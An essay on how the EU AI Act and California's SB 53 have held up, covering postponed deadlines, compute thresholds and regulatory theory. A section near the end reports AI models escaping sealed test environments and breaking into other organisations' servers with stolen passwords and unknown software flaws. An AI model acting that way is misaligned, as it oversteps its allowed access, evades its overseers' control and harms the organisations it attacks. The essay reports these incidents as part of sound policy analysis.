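India, Spain and Brazil have only drafted rules on payment for AI training, but the European Union and California have already passed laws on the safety of AI models. Legislators wrote the technical definitions in both laws while the products were changing quickly. As of December 2026, there is some evidence of how well those definitions have held up.

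### From uses to models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when regulators elsewhere were mostly publishing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put most of its duties on listed "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants and marking exams. It required little of chatbot providers beyond telling people they were talking to a machine.

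Sorting AI systems by use suits a product that does one job. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows what employers will do with it and can test it for that. A general chatbot can rank applicants or write a poem, and its provider could truthfully say that it had intended neither use. Most of the duties would then have fallen on the recruiter, who could not inspect the training data.

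Governments had started on this problem before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot. The text included rules for "general purpose AI systems" but left the details to a later Commission act. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models". The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

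The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), kept the list of uses and added separate rules for general-purpose models. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

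The EU benefited from being slow. If it had passed the 2021 AI Act proposal within eighteen months, the law's main rule for ChatGPT would have been a duty to disclose that it was a machine.

### The dates that moved

The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, still don't apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The table gives the dates as finally adopted and the original dates listed by the law firm Cooley.

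| Rule | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
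| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

The amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards for high-risk systems and to several countries not having set up the bodies that would check compliance. A standard turns a legal requirement such as "accuracy" into tests that a company can run. The standards may have been late because the technology kept moving, but the regulation does not give that as a reason. Like Germany's failure to notify its press publishers' right, the delay looks more like a result of incomplete preparation than of an outdated definition.

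The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore paid for work that their competitors could put off for another sixteen months. As a result, companies may be less willing to prepare early for the new deadline.

The same regulation also tightened the Act by adding a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images. Its preamble cites the spread of these systems since 2024 as the reason. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. That wording describes what a system does to people, so it should still apply when the image generators of 2026 are obsolete.

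### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek changes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Office's powers go. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told the legal news service MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict a model in the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 of the Act lists those measures as requests, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine of 3% of turnover. Scannell is right that the Office cannot take a model off the market itself, but the threat of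 that fine makes its requests fairly strong.

The 2026 regulation gave the Office further powers over AI products that a company builds on its own model. The Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. The French competition authority accepted the same kind of binding promises from Google.

The Office had trouble getting access to some models earlier in 2026, including Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, according to The Next Web. The Next Web later reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that by September the agency was testing two frontier models, one of them after months of negotiation.

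### A number as a legal test

Legislators chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which general-purpose models are dangerous enough for the stricter duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk.

Before training starts, a company can calculate how much compute it will use, and the figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the finished model. But compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute thresholds as a first filter. Crossing one would trigger notification and closer study, and the company's obligations would depend on the results. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other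 measures.

The AI Act broadly follows that design. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, lists the criteria, which include the size of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

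The Commission can also change the figure without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold outdated. Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the change and can extend that by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. Australia's news charge has no comparable way to change its exclusion of services that rely mainly on language models.

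### California's threshold and the models below it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts.

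A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. Every frontier developer must publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against staff who report serious dangers. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

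On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also gives the company's record of how well its models predict text. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that "in many cases they used considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply guesses that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26, which Kaplan's wording allows.

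SB 53 therefore probably still covers Anthropic as a company. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. It must keep its framework and protect its whistleblowers. But the law requires safety reports only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic need not publish one for a Claude model below it, however capable the model is. The law also defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, so if a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations caused a disaster, its developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

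A company that had never crossed the line would owe nothing at all. That matters more every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today × 6^(−t)

A model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about fifteen months.

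The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computation threshold, but only the legislature can change California's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The statute also doesn't mention computation used to generate artificial training data, which the AI Act's preamble counts. A developer could therefore use a large amount of computation to train one model, use that model to generate training data for a second, and keep the second below California's threshold.

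### Too many models and too few

The same fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because more training runs exceed it each year as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

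Raising the compute threshold would exempt middling models, but also efficient models that are as dangerous as last year's largest. Lowering it would cover both. No single number separates the two groups, which is a good reason to use compute only as a filter. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload stable, but it would also drop a dangerous model from the list merely because someone else had trained a bigger one.

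OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it would have covered the efficient Claude models that a compute measure misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

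The Commission could add a measure like this to the AI Act by delegated act, because Article 51 lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators. California would need to pass a new statute to add one.

### Agents that left the laboratory

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. They used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later Anthropic reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Google reported a similar incident in September.

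The AI Act does not obviously apply to any of this. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate paragraph exempts models developed only for scientific research. The legislature wanted to protect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to a recital.

Article 2 also states that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI had planned no such trial on Hugging Face's servers. Read literally, the Act would therefore exempt the break-in, even though it would cover a careful field test with informed participants. A court would have good reason to avoid that result. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which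 campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the law cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The second argument works if the company later releases the model, because its duties then cover the earlier stages too. If the company never releases it, no market placement triggers those duties, so a company that scrapped an escaped model could have fewer duties than one that sold it.

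The facts may make OpenAI's case easier for the Commission. Faegre Drinker names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, which implies that Sol was already public. MLex, however, describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market, the exemption for work before release would not cover tests of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Formal investigations could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc 2026) quotes people who say officials might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, does not think case-by-case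 assessment gives enough legal certainty. He told MLex that the Act needs an update if the broad reading of the exemption is right.

The assumption behind this gap is older than AI, so early drafting alone does not explain it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". A toy or a lift rarely hurts anyone outside the factory before its maker sells it, so product law starts with the sale. Legislators applied that approach to software that can act over the internet while it is still in testing.

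A year later, California's SB 53 covered some internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk.

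### Theories of when to legislate

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology and change is difficult. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

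People cite the Collingridge dilemma in support of both early and late legislation. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and continuing to look for signs that they are wrong. By that standard the EU's threshold is better than California's, though both numbers may turn out to be wrong.

Drafters often try to escape the dilemma with technology-neutral wording, which describes an activity or a harm instead of a technique, as Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive does. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, criticized the practice in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argued that a neutral law extends automatically to new technologies that may upset the balance the legislature struck for the old ones. A law that names a technology expires in practice when people stop using that technology, which forces the legislature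 to reconsider.

The EU's text and data mining exception supports Ohm's argument that specific laws are more likely to get a second look. Its broad wording probably covers the training of chatbots that compete with the press, and no one in 2019 had to decide whether that was fair. But even a specific law is reconsidered only if legislators choose to do it. Germany left its 2013 press publishers' right in place for six years, although it earned publishers almost nothing.

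In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that technological change can cause for law. There may be no rule for a new activity, an existing rule may be unclear when applied to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. Neutral wording cannot prevent all of these, and they call for different repairs. The dispute over escaped agents is about unclear law, so a court or a Commission guideline could settle it next year. California's threshold is clear but covers too little, which guidance cannot fix.

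### Laws that expire and laws under review

Sofia Ranchordás defends two more tools in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. An experimental law applies for a limited time or to a limited group, and the legislature evaluates the results before deciding whether to extend it to everyone.

The AI Act has review clauses rather than a sunset clause. Under Article 112, the Commission must check every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must report on the supervision system and the AI Office by August 2028, on the whole Act by August 2029, and on enforcement by August 2031. If nobody acts on a report, the law stays in force, whereas a sunset clause would cause it to expire.

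Expiry would be dangerous for a law that works through a threat. If Australia's 2021 code had been due to lapse after three years, Google and Meta could have dragged out the talks until it did. An AI company facing a costly safety duty with a known end date would have a similar reason to delay, and each renewal would give it another chance to lobby. Expiry fits a narrow technical rule better. California could have kept its duties but let its 10^26 compute threshold lapse after two years, so that the legislature had to choose a new threshold.

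### Acting early or waiting

The best evidence for acting early is the escape of OpenAI's agents. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that Brussels had learned of the incident from a corporate blog. The documents the Commission received voluntarily were not enough, and it could demand answers only because the Act already existed. An early duty to report gives the regulator information it would otherwise have to wait for. Waiting also risks a harm so large that nobody can legislate afterwards.

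An early law can direct effort to the wrong place. Companies and regulators spent years on a list of high-risk uses, but the most alarming incidents of 2026 came from laboratory tests that the list doesn't mention. This is a strong argument against detailed early rules, but a weak one against a simple duty to report incidents, which would have been useful however the technology developed.

One argument for waiting is that if the EU had passed its AI law quickly in 2021, the law would have contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Existing law also applies in the meantime, so hacking into a company's servers was illegal long before the AI Act. But waiting has drawbacks too. By the time Canada passed its news law, Meta no longer wanted news. AI companies are growing faster than the platforms did, and a legislature that waits will face richer opponents and voters who use AI every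 day.

On balance, the 2026 evidence favours enacting disclosure and reporting duties early, and setting numbers and lists through a procedure that can change them within months.

### When a company stays away

Under most payment laws, publishers get nothing from a platform that drops news, as Canada found with Meta. A safety law regulates how a company behaves and involves no price to negotiate. If a developer decides it cannot meet the EU's duties and keeps a risky model out of Europe, Europeans lose a useful product but also avoid some of the danger the law was meant to reduce. Threatening to leave therefore gives a company less leverage against a safety law.

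A developer with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €5 billion from Europe, would face a fine of at most €600 million. Few companies would give up their European sales to avoid that fine, unless compliance meant changing the product everywhere.

Withholding a model from Europe reduces the risk only if the danger comes from European customers using it. An agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco can attack a server in Frankfurt whether or not its developer sells anything in Germany, and MLex reported in September that OpenAI's models had been involved in an incident with a German website. Holding back a release may even leave a model where the law is weakest, because the developer can keep using it for its own research under the exemption that lawyers are now arguing about. The summer's break-ins happened during that kind of research.
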